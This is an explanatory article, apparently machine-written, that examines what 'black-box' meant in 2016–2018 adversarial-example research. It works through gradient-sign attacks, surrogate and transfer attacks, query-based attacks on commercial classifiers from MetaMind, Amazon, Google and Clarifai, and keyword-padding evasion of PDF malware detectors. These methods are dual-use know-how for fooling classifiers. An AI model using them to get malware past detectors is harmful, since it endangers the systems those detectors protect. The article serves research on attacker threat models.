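# What "black-box" meant in adversarial attack papers of 2016–2018, and what their attackers already knew

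## How an attack can work without seeing inside the model

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. It may be a photograph of a stop sign with faint noise added, which a network labels as a yield sign, or a malicious PDF padded with harmless keywords until a detector no longer flags it. Researchers sort such attacks by what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the target model, including its parameters (the numbers it learned in training), while a black-box attacker does not have the parameters.

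Between 2016 and 2018, many papers reported successful black-box attacks on image classifiers and malware detectors. "Black-box" meant little more than that the attacker lacked the model's parameters. Some attackers had the same training images as the target's owner. Others knew the network's design, or the list of features that a malware detector computes from a file. Judging how much that knowledge helped requires understanding roughly how the attacks work.

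### Classifiers, gradients and a one-step attack

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers and returns a label from a fixed set. For a handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale images, the list has 784 numbers, one for each pixel. Most classifiers compute a score for every possible label, often a probability, and output the label with the highest score. A neural network computes its scores in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a fixed function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a toy network of two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which has six weights and three biases. Networks for images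 have hundreds of thousands or millions of parameters. A network's architecture is the number, type and arrangement of its layers.

To train a network, a program runs labelled examples through it, measures the error with a loss function, and computes the gradient, which lists how fast the loss would change with each parameter. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the input, and adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss.

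Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters and J the loss. ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. So every pixel moves by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

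Suppose a classifier computes one raw score from four pixels, s = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄. A positive score means label A, and the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. The image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) has a score of 0.9, so A gets a probability of 71%. To lower the score, the attacker decreases the pixels with positive weights and increases the pixels with negative ones. If each pixel changes by ε = 0.2, the image becomes (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.9). The score drops by 0.2 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 1.6, to −0.7, and the probability of A falls to 33%.

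A shift of 0.2 is easy to see in four pixels. With 784 pixels and weights of the same average size, a shift of about 0.001 per pixel would lower the score just as much. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because these tiny changes add up. On a simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s, their method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A deeper network for all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images at the same ε.

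### Two routes without the parameters

The formula contains the parameters θ, so an attacker who doesn't know them cannot evaluate it. But the four-pixel attack used only the signs of the weights, and an attacker may be able to get those from another source.

One source is a surrogate, a model that the attacker trains and attacks in place of the target. If the surrogate's weights have the right sign everywhere except at the second pixel, an attack computed on it lowers the target's score by 1.2 instead of 1.6, and the label still flips. If the sign is wrong at the fourth pixel instead, where the target's weight is larger, the drop is only 0.8. The score stays just above zero and the attack fails, though it would succeed with ε = 0.3. This method, called a transfer attack, can tolerate a fair number of errors in the surrogate if the attacker changes the input more.

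A surrogate can get most signs right because models that learn the same task from similar data tend to learn similar functions. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, their 2016 attack on commercial services, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues compared gradient signs in surrogate and target networks for handwritten digits and found them strongly correlated, most of all for pixels near the centre of the image. The match is far from complete, however. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested an ordinary digit network, it misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples crafted on a model of its own kind, but only 40.9% of those crafted on a network hardened by training on adversarial examples. An attacker without the target's parameters can still benefit from knowing its training images, architecture or training procedure, because using the same ones brings the surrogate closer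 to the target and can be expected to narrow a gap like this.

The other source is the target itself, if it answers queries. Suppose the attacker raises the first pixel of the example by 0.01 and submits the image again. The probability of A goes from 71.1% to 71.5%, so the first weight is positive. Three more queries give the signs of the other three weights. Because this model is simple, the attacker can also undo the logistic function, find that the raw score rose by 0.02, and divide by 0.01 to get a weight of exactly 2. Attacks that use the probabilities a model returns are called score-based.

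An attacker who receives only the label learns almost nothing from the probe, because the label is "A" both before and after it. The label is informative only when a change is large enough to flip it, so a decision-based attack, which sees only labels, has to work from inputs near the boundary between two labels. Both kinds of attack also have to query the model, and the crude method above needs one query for every pixel.

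An attacker can combine the two routes by sending inputs to the target, recording the labels it returns, and training the surrogate on the labeled inputs. In the lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) notes that an attacker who trains a surrogate on their own data relies somewhat on luck, while one who can query the target can work to improve the odds.

### Where the two words came from

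Software testers used the terms "black-box" and "white-box" before machine-learning researchers did. A black-box test checks a program against its specification using only its inputs and outputs, while a white-box test uses the source code to choose inputs that exercise particular paths. The textbook *The Art of Software Testing* suggests combining elements of both, because exhaustive testing of either kind is generally impossible. In testing, the terms describe two ways of designing tests, and the same person can use both on the same program.

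In cryptography, "black-box" and "white-box" describe how much an adversary can see. *White-Box Cryptography* (Bock, Bos and colleagues, 2019) recounts that security evaluations traditionally treated a cipher's implementation as a black box and considered only its inputs and outputs. In the late 1990s, Kocher and colleagues pointed out that real devices also leak information through their timing and power consumption, and cryptographers developed a "grey-box" model to cover such leaks. In 2002, *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications* (Chow, Eisen and colleagues) introduced the white-box attacker, who has "total visibility" into the software, for instance because the attacker owns the device that runs it. Cryptographers also speak of an oracle, a system that answers the adversary's chosen queries without revealing how it produces the answers.

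In cryptography, a black-box attacker knows more than the name suggests. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, so a black-box attacker on a standard cipher such as AES knows the entire algorithm. Machine learning has no obvious equivalent of the key. If only the parameters count as the key, a black-box attacker may know the architecture, training data and training procedure, but if the whole model counts, the attacker may know none of these. The metaphor of an open or closed box doesn't account for an attacker who knows how a model was designed but can't see inside it.

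### How researchers described attackers before 2016

Researchers who worked on spam and malware had more detailed descriptions than this. Their field is older than the study of adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the start of the older field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how to trick spam filters by changing a few words.

The 2013 conference paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, lists five things an attacker may have: all or part of the training set, the feature representation (how the system turns a file or an email into numbers), the type of learning algorithm, the trained model, and feedback from the classifier. It uses these to define two scenarios. With perfect knowledge, the attacker has the features, the type of classifier and the trained model. With limited knowledge,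 the attacker still has the features and the type of classifier, but must collect a surrogate dataset from the same source as the original and train a surrogate classifier on it, using the target's labels if the target can be queried.

They tried both on detectors of malicious PDF files, which counted about 100 keywords in each file. The attacker could add keywords but not remove them. With perfect knowledge, five to ten additions got past a linear classifier almost every time. With limited knowledge and only 100 surrogate files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, the attack worked nearly as often. But the limited attacker still knew a lot about the target. The 100 files came from the same collection of 1,000 as the target's training data, and the surrogate was the same type of classifier and counted the same keywords.

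A year later, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov gave each kind of knowledge a letter: F for the feature set, T for the training data, and C for the classification algorithm and its settings. An attacker's knowledge of each can be high or low, which makes eight scenarios. Their target was PDFrate, a public web service that rated how malicious a PDF looked as a percentage. Its developers had published descriptions of 135 of its 202 features, and Šrndić and Laskov could manipulate 68 of them.

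An attacker who knew only the features lowered the median score of 100 malicious files from almost 100% to about 33%. An attacker who also knew the training set and the algorithm lowered it only a little further, to about 28%. The feature-only attacker used a surrogate of a different type from the target, and it classified just 61% of the target's training files correctly. This attacker did have some help beyond knowing the features, since Šrndić and Laskov scaled them with averages and standard deviations from the target's training set.

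They concluded that knowledge of the features matters most, but they tested only the four scenarios in which the attacker has that knowledge. They left the other scenarios to future work because they knew of no technique for them. Their experiments therefore showed only that knowing the training data and algorithm adds little once the attacker knows the features.

This scheme has no letter for queries. Šrndić and Laskov discuss them separately, saying that a careful attacker would avoid them because the operator might notice. They also remark that PDFrate revealed more than it needed to by returning a percentage instead of a verdict.

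In November 2015 Papernot and colleagues proposed a scale for attacks on deep networks, "loosely organized" from the strongest attacker to the weakest. The right-hand column below, which is not part of their scheme, separates what the attacker knows beforehand from what the attacker gets from the running model.

| Level | What the attacker has | Knowledge or access |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and architecture | Training data, training algorithm, cost function, layers, weights and biases | Knowledge |
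| Architecture | Layers, weights and biases | Knowledge |
| Training data | A surrogate dataset from the same distribution, but not the architecture | Knowledge |
| Oracle | The target's answers to inputs that the attacker chooses, possibly limited in number | Access |
| Samples | Pairs of inputs and outputs that the attacker cannot choose | Access |

The two lowest levels come from cryptography. Papernot and colleagues compare the oracle to a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the adversary picks messages and sees them encrypted. They compare the samples to a known-plaintext attack, in which the adversary only collects messages with their encryptions.

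Real attackers do not fit on a single scale of five levels, each less powerful than the one above. The limited-knowledge attacker of 2013 had similar data and could also query the target, so it belonged at two levels at once. An attacker who knows the layers but not the weights fits no level, because "architecture" on this scale includes the weights. It is also unclear whether a dataset is always worth more than an oracle. An attacker may well learn more from thousands of queries that return probabilities than from a hundred files of the right kind.

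Papers also disagreed on what "white-box" and "black-box" meant. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, from November 2016, counts an attack as white-box if the adversary has some information about the model or its original training data, even a summary of that data. By this definition, an attacker who trains a surrogate on the target's own training images is white-box, though other papers of the period called the same attacker black-box.

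### Seven questions for every black-box attack

Asking about each item separately is more useful. Goodfellow complained in 2018 that papers used "black box" inconsistently, and one of his slides has a similar list of questions. The list below omits the parameters because a black-box attacker lacks them by definition. The first five items concern the attacker's knowledge, and the last two concern interaction access, meaning what the attacker can get from the running model.

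1. Task and labels. Does the attacker know what the classifier is for, and the full list of labels it can return? Nearly every attacker knows the task, if only because a user of the system would.
2. Training data. Does the attacker hold the target's own training set, part of it, other data from the same source, or nothing of the kind?
3. Architecture. Does the attacker know the type of model, or its exact layers?
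4. Training procedure or defense. Does the attacker know how the owner trained the model, and whether the owner hardened it against attack?
5. Features and preprocessing. Does the attacker know which features a malware detector computes, or how an image system resizes, crops or compresses a picture before classifying it?
6. Queries allowed. Can the attacker send inputs to the target before the final attempt, and how many?
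7. Feedback returned. Does each answer contain the scores for all labels, the scores for a few, or only the winning label?

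## The 2016 attack on MetaMind, Amazon and Google

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues fooled classifiers on commercial services run by Amazon, Google and MetaMind, a startup that trained deep networks on data its customers uploaded. Their attack queries the target and uses its outputs to train a surrogate. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) notes that many researchers of this period tested their defenses against this attack to show that they worked in a black-box setting.

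### The attacker as described

The attacker in this paper can only submit an input and read the label that comes back. The attacker doesn't see probabilities, doesn't know the number, type or size of the network's layers, and has neither the training data nor any other large dataset. Earlier attacks needed either the details of the network or a labeled training set that the attacker collected independently. Papernot and colleagues point out that tens of thousands of labeled examples are expensive to collect. But a hosted classifier labels whatever a customer sends it, so the attacker can use the target to get labels.

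Choosing which inputs to send is difficult. Querying every possible input would give a perfect copy of the target, but even if each of the 784 pixels in a digit image could only be black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ images. Papernot and colleagues tried sending random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from the target's labels, probably because noise looks nothing like a digit. The attack therefore starts with a few real examples and builds artificial ones from them.

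### How the attack builds its surrogate

The procedure has five steps, and the attacker repeats the last three.

1. Collect a small set of realistic inputs, S₀. For a digit classifier, ten images of each digit are enough. These are the seed images.
2. Choose an architecture for the surrogate F. For pictures, the usual choice is a convolutional network, whose first layers scan the image with small filters.
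3. Send every new input x to the target and record the label it returns, Õ(x).
4. Train the surrogate from scratch on all the inputs labeled so far.
5. Make one altered copy of every input in the set, add the copies to the set, and go back to step 3.

Step 5 is called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, and its formula is

S_ρ₊₁ = {x + λ · sign(J_F(x)[Õ(x)]) : x ∈ S_ρ} ∪ S_ρ

Here ρ counts the rounds, and J_F(x) is the surrogate's Jacobian, a table with a row for each label and a column for each pixel. Each entry is the rate at which that label's score changes with that pixel. The attacker takes the row for the label the target returned, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by a small step λ, usually 0.1. The ∪ keeps the old inputs in the set, so the set doubles in size every round.

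Suppose the surrogate is the four-pixel classifier from the previous section, and the target has labeled the image (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7) as A. The signs in the row for A are +, −, +, −, so the attacker shifts each pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its sign, which gives (0.7, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6), and asks the target to label this new image too. The attacker queries in the directions where the surrogate's output changes fastest because those queries should reveal the most about where the target's boundaries are.

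As printed, the formula raises the surrogate's score for the label the target gave. But *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018), which rebuilt the attack, describes the step as identical to the fast gradient sign method, which lowers that score. A later refinement flips the sign of λ every few rounds, so it uses both directions. Papernot and colleagues found that this improved the surrogate, perhaps because repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their permitted range.

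After a fixed number of rounds, the attacker uses the fast gradient sign method to craft adversarial examples on the surrogate, since the attacker knows all its parameters, and sends them to the target. The surrogate doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its decision boundaries are close enough to the target's.

### MetaMind

For the first test, Papernot and colleagues opened a MetaMind account and uploaded 50,000 training images from MNIST. MetaMind's software chose the architecture and the training procedure. It held back a tenth of the images for testing, and the classifier it made available after 36 hours labeled 94.97% of them correctly. The researchers could only send the classifier images and receive labels.

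They ran the attack with two sets of seed images. The first was 150 images from the MNIST test set, which MetaMind had never received. They used 100 for training and the other 50 for validation. They made the second set by drawing 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, ten of each, and converting the drawings to MNIST's format of 28 × 28 grey-scale pixels. Six rounds of doubling turned 100 images into 6,400, so each surrogate needed about that many labels from MetaMind.

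Neither surrogate was a good digit classifier. With augmentation, the accuracy of the surrogate built from MNIST seeds rose from 24.86% to 81.20%, and that of the surrogate built from drawings rose from 18.70% to 67.00%. Papernot and colleagues then used each surrogate to alter all 10,000 MNIST test images, with ε = 0.3 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. MetaMind's classifier got 84.24% of the images wrong when they were altered using the first surrogate and 78.72% when they were altered using the second. It would have misclassified about 5% without any attack.

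A change of 0.3 turns a black background visibly grey, though Papernot and colleagues say people can still recognize the digits. Noise alone would not have fooled the classifiers as often. In a separate test on MNIST by Juuti and colleagues, random changes of about 0.25 per pixel fooled the target only 7.5% of the time.

MetaMind's classifier seems to have been an easy target, however. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, an earlier version of the same paper, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) also attacked a digit network that they had trained themselves to 99.50% accuracy. Even examples made on a surrogate with the same architecture fooled this network only 22.35% of the time at ε = 0.25 and 75.74% at ε = 0.4. The MetaMind attack beat the higher rate with a smaller change and no knowledge of the architecture. Juuti and colleagues'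 rebuilt attack had a similarly modest success rate of 24.4% at ε ≈ 0.25, although they let it run to 102,400 queries. When they crafted the final examples in eleven small steps instead of one, the rate rose to 57.4%.

### Traffic signs

The second target was a network that classified 43 types of German traffic sign from the GTSRB benchmark. Papernot and colleagues trained this one on their own machine, without an outside company, using 35,000 images. They first resized every image to 32 × 32 pixels, subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation.

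The attacker started from the first 500 or the first 1,000 images of the benchmark's test set and again ran six rounds. At ε = 0.3, between 64.24% and 69.03% of the altered signs fooled the target, depending on the surrogate. The surrogate built from 500 images was 60.12% accurate, compared with 71.42% for the other two, but its adversarial examples transferred about as well.

These figures come from a setting more favorable to the attacker than the MetaMind ones. The target had two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. All three surrogates had two convolutional layers and two or three fully connected ones, so they differed from the target mainly in layer width. The benchmark contains up to 30 photographs of each physical sign, taken in sequence from different distances. Juuti and colleagues kept the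 signs in their seeds apart from those in their test images, and say that the 2016 experiment did not. Its surrogates may therefore have trained on other photographs of the signs that Papernot and colleagues used to test the attack.

The attack probably also took many queries. If the set doubled every round, as it did for the digits, 500 seeds would have led to 32,000 queries and 1,000 seeds to 64,000, which is nearly twice the number of images in the target's training set. An attacker who doesn't need a large labeled dataset at the start may still have to build one by querying the target.

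### Other kinds of model, Amazon and Google

MetaMind advertised deep learning, so its attacker knew what kind of model to imitate. In May 2016 Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, took up the case where the attacker doesn't know even this. They compared deep networks with four other kinds of classifier:

- logistic regression, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, as the four-pixel example did;
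- support vector machines, here also linear, which place the boundary as far as possible from the training examples;
- decision trees, which apply a series of yes-or-no tests to individual pixels;
- nearest-neighbor classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training image.

The companion paper first measured transfer between models of the same kind trained on different data. Papernot and colleagues divided the 50,000 MNIST training images into five separate sets of 10,000 and trained one model of each kind on each set. At ε = 0.3, adversarial examples crafted on one deep network fooled another at least 49% of the time, and those crafted on one logistic regression model fooled another more than 94% of the time. So adversarial examples can transfer between a surrogate and a target that share no training images, provided that their images come from the same source.

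In the tests of transfer between different kinds of model, every model was trained on the same 50,000 images, which an attacker without the training data could not have arranged. Support vector machines misclassified 91.43% of the examples crafted on logistic regression, and decision trees misclassified 87.42%. The deep network was much harder to fool, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples from any source. A vote among all five models misclassified up to 44.14%.

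Judging by these rates, an attacker can often succeed with a surrogate of a different kind from the target, though less easily when the target is a deep network. The rates measure only transfer. The attacker still has to train a surrogate from the target's labels, and the success of that step also depended on the kinds of model involved. After nine rounds of augmentation, a deep surrogate agreed with a deep target on 78.01% of test images, or 89.28% with the refinement that flips the sign of λ. When the target was a decision tree, agreement was only about 61% to 63%. Support vector machine surrogates agreed with support vector machine targets on 79.80% of images but with deep networks on only 11.98%, barely more than chance for ten digits.

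Papernot and colleagues also cut the number of queries with reservoir sampling, which picks a fixed number of inputs at random to augment instead of augmenting all of them. Three ordinary rounds, each doubling the set, take it from 100 seeds to 800 inputs. Three more rounds with reservoir sampling add 400 inputs each, bringing the set to 2,000 instead of the 6,400 that doubling would produce.

They then uploaded the MNIST training set to Amazon's and Google's prediction services, which trained classifiers with accuracies of 92.17% and about 92%, respectively. The attacker again had 100 seeds from the MNIST test set and used only the labels the services returned, although Amazon's also offered confidence values. The table gives the share of adversarial examples misclassified at ε = 0.3.

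| Queries | Amazon, deep surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, deep surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Surprised by the Amazon result, Papernot and colleagues searched Amazon's documentation and found that the service used logistic regression. That explains much of the attack's success, since logistic regression had been the most vulnerable kind of model in their own comparison. It also explains why the logistic regression surrogate, which happened to be the same kind of model as the target, did better than the deep one at 800 queries. By 6,400 queries the deep surrogate had caught up, so for this target the attacker could make up for guessing the wrong kind of model by making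 more queries.

Google had not disclosed what kind of model it used. Papernot and colleagues suspected that it was equally simple, partly because a standard defense failed. They added the adversarial examples to the training data and had Google's service train a new classifier, but it misclassified 94.2% of the examples made with a new surrogate after three rounds and 100% after six.

The rates above 90% therefore come from two classifiers, at least one of them linear, with accuracies of about 92% on an easy task. They are good evidence that the attack worked on the commercial services of 2016, but much weaker evidence of how well it would work against a strong network, for which the companion paper's transfer rates were far lower.

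### What the attackers knew

Papernot and colleagues concede that the attacker must have "some partial knowledge" of the target's input and expected output, for example that it takes images and sorts them into classes. The answers to the seven questions from the previous section show that the attacker knew more than this.

| | MetaMind, MNIST seeds | MetaMind, hand-drawn seeds | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
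| Task and labels | Known: ten digits | Known: ten digits | Known: 43 types of sign |
| Training data | 150 other images from the same collection | None, only 100 drawings | 500 or 1,000 other images from the same benchmark |
| Architecture | Known to be a deep network, layers unknown | Known to be a deep network, layers unknown | Officially unknown, but the surrogates resembled it |
| Training procedure or defense | Unknown | Unknown | Officially unknown, but chosen by the same researchers |
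| Features and preprocessing | Input format known: 28 × 28, grey-scale | Input format known: 28 × 28, grey-scale | Input size and rescaling known |
| Queries | About 6,400 | About 6,400 | Probably 32,000 or 64,000 |
| Feedback | Label only | Label only | Label only |

The attacks on Amazon and Google matched the first column, except that the attackers didn't know the target was a deep network and sent between 800 and 6,400 queries.

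Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, objected that only the model and the training process were a black box in this work, because the attacker controlled the training and test sets. They applied a stricter standard in their own attack on Clarifai, an online image classifier whose training data and list of labels they did not know.

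The objection is right about the people who ran the experiment, who chose and uploaded the dataset, but it is less convincing about the attacker they were simulating. That attacker never trained on the 50,000 uploaded images, and in the hand-drawn run the surrogate's training set contained no MNIST images. Papernot and colleagues added this run to rule out that the attack depended on similarities between MNIST's training and test sets. Replacing the MNIST seeds with hand-drawn digits lowered the attack's success rate from 84.24% to 78.72%, so for handwritten digits the attacker did not need images from the same source as the target's training data.

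The drawings still covered the same ten labels as the target's data, in equal numbers and in the right format. Anyone can draw ten passable examples of each digit in a few minutes, but seeds for most other tasks are harder to make. The traffic-sign experiment had no comparable control, and its seeds were photographs from the target's own benchmark. For a task with 1,000 labels, ten seeds per label would mean 10,000 realistic images, and doubling that set six times would mean 640,000 queries. Reservoir sampling would reduce the number of queries but not the number of seeds.

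Real images also help the attacker more than the success of the hand-drawn run might suggest. Juuti and colleagues trained surrogate digit classifiers only on seed images labelled by the target, with no artificial images. When they raised the number of seeds from 5 to 50 per digit, the share of adversarial examples that transferred rose from 20% to 48%. All of these seeds came from MNIST, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of having more images from the effect of having images from the right source.

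Papernot and colleagues' other safeguard was to let an outside company train the target. They call these the first "correctly blinded" experiments of this kind, which is a fair description of the architecture and training procedure. They could not have tuned their surrogate to the details of MetaMind's network, because they never learned them. But they knew the data, the labels and the input format, because they had supplied all three. In the traffic-sign experiment, they trained the target themselves, so nothing about it was hidden from them.

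### How much the architecture mattered

Papernot and colleagues say the attacker loses little by not knowing the architecture. They tested this on the digit network they had trained themselves. They trained nine surrogates from the same MNIST seeds, using six rounds of augmentation. Surrogate A had the target's architecture, and the other eight differed in the number, type or size of their layers. The table below sorts the surrogates by how many of their adversarial examples fooled the target at ε = 0.4. It leaves out the final layer, which was the same in all nine.

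| Surrogate | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers | Surrogate's accuracy | Transfer to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy of the target) | 2 | 2 | 82.81% | 75.74% |
| L | 1 | 2 | 75.43% | 65.95% |
| F | 2 | 1 | 79.19% | 64.28% |
| H | 1 | 2 | 74.67% | 63.44% |
| M | 1 | 2, with a different activation function | 76.04% | 62.00% |
| G | 2 | 0 | 78.31% | 61.17% |
| K | 0 | 3 | 70.75% | 54.45% |
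| J | 0 | 2 | 68.99% | 47.03% |
| I | 0 | 3 | 71.25% | 43.48% |

Papernot and colleagues conclude from these numbers that the choice of architecture has "a limited impact" on transfer, and note that removing all convolutional layers causes the biggest drop. But the copy of the target was almost ten points ahead of the next best surrogate and 32 points ahead of the worst. The other five convolutional surrogates are within five points of each other, and a single figure for each is not enough to tell whether those differences are meaningful, but the gaps between the copy, the other convolutional surrogates and the surrogates without convolutional layers are much larger.

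Papernot and colleagues also take a graph of transfer against ε as confirmation that architecture matters little. As ε grows, the curves for the eight other architectures level off between 72.24% and 80.21%, though the copy still does best. In the earlier version, they also remark that the curves fall into two groups, one for surrogates with convolutional layers and one for those without.

The levels the curves reach at large ε are a poor measure of what an attacker gains from knowing the architecture. At ε = 0.5, black pixels can rise and white pixels can fall to the same middle grey, which would erase the digit. Almost any surrogate may do well when the attacker can change the image that much. Papernot and colleagues advise against going above 0.4, partly because larger values bring little improvement. That is hard to reconcile with their numbers for the weaker surrogates. Surrogate I transferred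 at 43.48% at ε = 0.4, so its curve must climb by at least another 28 points before it levels off. The surrogates' transfer rates become similar only above the recommended limit of 0.4.

Across the nine surrogates in the same table, the correlation between a surrogate's accuracy and how well its adversarial examples transfer is about 0.88, on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Papernot and colleagues had reported no apparent correlation in the earlier version. The traffic-sign surrogates do not follow this pattern, but there were only three of them. For the digits, a better-suited architecture seems to have improved both the surrogate's accuracy and the transfer of its adversarial examples.

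As Papernot and colleagues rightly point out, an attacker who knows that the target classifies images would try a convolutional network first. This would have lowered the success rate by 10 to 15 points compared with an exact copy of the target's architecture, but the attack would still have fooled the target more than 60% of the time. The loss of 21 to 32 points occurred only with surrogates that had no convolutional layers, which would have been an odd choice for images in 2016. Juuti and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transferred better from surrogates with the target's architecture, so the copy's advantage was probably not limited to one experiment. An attacker could succeed without knowing the exact layers, but would have done noticeably better by knowing them or inferring them through queries.

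## Transfer between models trained on the same images

The attacker that Papernot and colleagues simulated had no training set and had to build one through queries. In many other, simpler black-box attacks of the period, researchers took two networks trained on the same public dataset, crafted adversarial examples on one and tested them on the other. They called this a black-box attack because it never used the target's parameters. But both networks had learned the same labels from the same images, so to repeat the attack outside the laboratory, an attacker would need the target's training set or a model someone else had trained on it.

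### Two halves of MNIST

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that gave adversarial examples their name, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues also measured how much a shared training set helps these examples transfer between models. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves and trained three small, fully connected networks. Two were trained on the first half, one with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and the other with hidden layers of 123 and 456 neurons. The third, trained on the second half, also had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

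For each network, they searched for the smallest change to each test image that would make the network misclassify it. These changes averaged about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, with pixel values between 0 and 1). They then gave the altered images to the other two networks, first as they were and then with the changes enlarged to 0.1. The table shows how often the target misclassified them. Each cell has two figures because either network in a pair can serve as the surrogate.

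| What surrogate and target had in common | Smallest change | Change enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images, but not layer sizes | 26.2% and 6.25% | 98% and 96% |
| Layer sizes, but not training images | 5.9% and 8.2% | 43% and 27% |
| Neither | 5.1% and 8.2% | 22% and 50% |

The smallest changes mostly transferred poorly, presumably because they push an image only just across the surrogate's boundary, and the target's boundary is in a slightly different place. With the enlarged changes, examples made for one network almost always fooled another trained on the same images, even though the networks' layers differed. They fooled networks with the same layers but different training images less than half the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors of less than 3%, so the examples did transfer between networks trained on different halves of the images, but Szegedy and colleagues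 noted that "their effectiveness decreases considerably".

The experiment used only three networks and one split, and the spread from 22% to 50% in the last cell suggests that single figures are not very reliable. Still, the gap between 96% and 50% is large. Both halves came from the same collection of digits, so an attacker who had to collect digits elsewhere might have done worse.

### ImageNet networks and Clarifai

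In 2016 Liu and colleagues extended the study of transfer to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories that had become the standard test for image classifiers. They downloaded five networks that others had trained on it: three versions of ResNet (with 50, 101 and 152 layers), VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They then picked 100 images from ImageNet's validation set that all five networks classified correctly.

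They first crafted examples on one network and tested them on the other four. In a non-targeted attack, where any wrong label counts, the examples fooled the other networks between 61% and 95% of the time. The average change, measured as a root mean square, was about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255. Having a similar architecture didn't reliably help. Examples crafted on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than examples crafted on the two larger ResNets did. In a targeted attack, where the attacker picks the wrong label in advance, the other networks almost never gave the chosen label, and the highest rate for any pair was 4%.

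Papernot and colleagues had explained transfer between models of handwritten digits by the similarity of the models' gradients. This explanation doesn't carry over easily to ImageNet, where Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular for most images. They found that the networks' decision boundaries were more alike. When they plotted a two-dimensional slice of the input space around one photograph, the regions where the five networks gave the correct label had similar outlines.

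To make targeted attacks transfer, they attacked several networks at once, on the theory that an image that fools many networks will probably fool one more. The attacker looks for the image x* that minimizes

−log((Σᵢ αᵢ Jᵢ(x*)) · 1_y*) + λ · d(x, x*)

Jᵢ(x*) is the list of probabilities that network i gives for the image, and the weights αᵢ add to 1, so the sum is an average over the networks. Multiplying by 1_y*, a list with a 1 at the chosen label y* and 0 everywhere else, picks out the average probability of that label. The last term penalizes the distance d between the altered image and the original, but in the experiments its weight λ was 0, and the step size controlled how much the image changed.

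Suppose four networks with equal weights give the chosen label probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.7, and the first term is about 0.36. The attack does fairly well by this measure, although it fails on the fourth network. In practice, too, some images failed to produce the chosen label even on networks in the ensemble.

Liu and colleagues attacked four of the networks together and tested the images on the fifth. The non-targeted images fooled it at least 94% of the time, with an average change of about 17. The targeted images produced the chosen label 38% to 46% of the time when the fifth network was a ResNet, 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, with a change of about 30. When the target was a ResNet, two of the four attacked networks were also ResNets, which may explain part of the higher rates. The attacker used similar networks trained on the same photographs, though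 not the target network itself.

For the last test, they sent some of the same images to Clarifai, which returned several tags for each picture, such as "bridge", "arch" and "river" for a viaduct. The researchers judged by eye whether the tags were wrong and whether they were close to the target label. Clarifai returned the tags "Buddha", "gold" and "temple" for a picture of rose hips that had been altered with "stupa" (a Buddhist monument) as the target label.

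Of the 100 targeted images crafted on VGG-16 alone, 57% received tags unrelated to the true content, and 2% received tags close to the chosen label. For the 100 crafted on an ensemble, the rates were 76% and 18%. The ensemble images also had larger changes (about 31, against 24), so the ensemble may not fully explain the higher rates. Liu and colleagues had tested the same 100 ensemble images on ResNet-152, so the results can be compared directly.

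| | ResNet-152 | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Known: the same 1,000 as the surrogates' | Unknown, and different from the surrogates' |
| Training data | The same as the surrogates' | Unknown |
| Architecture | Two other ResNets among the surrogates | Unknown |
| Queries used to craft the images | None | None |
| Images that produced the chosen label | 38% | 18%, counting any tag close to it |

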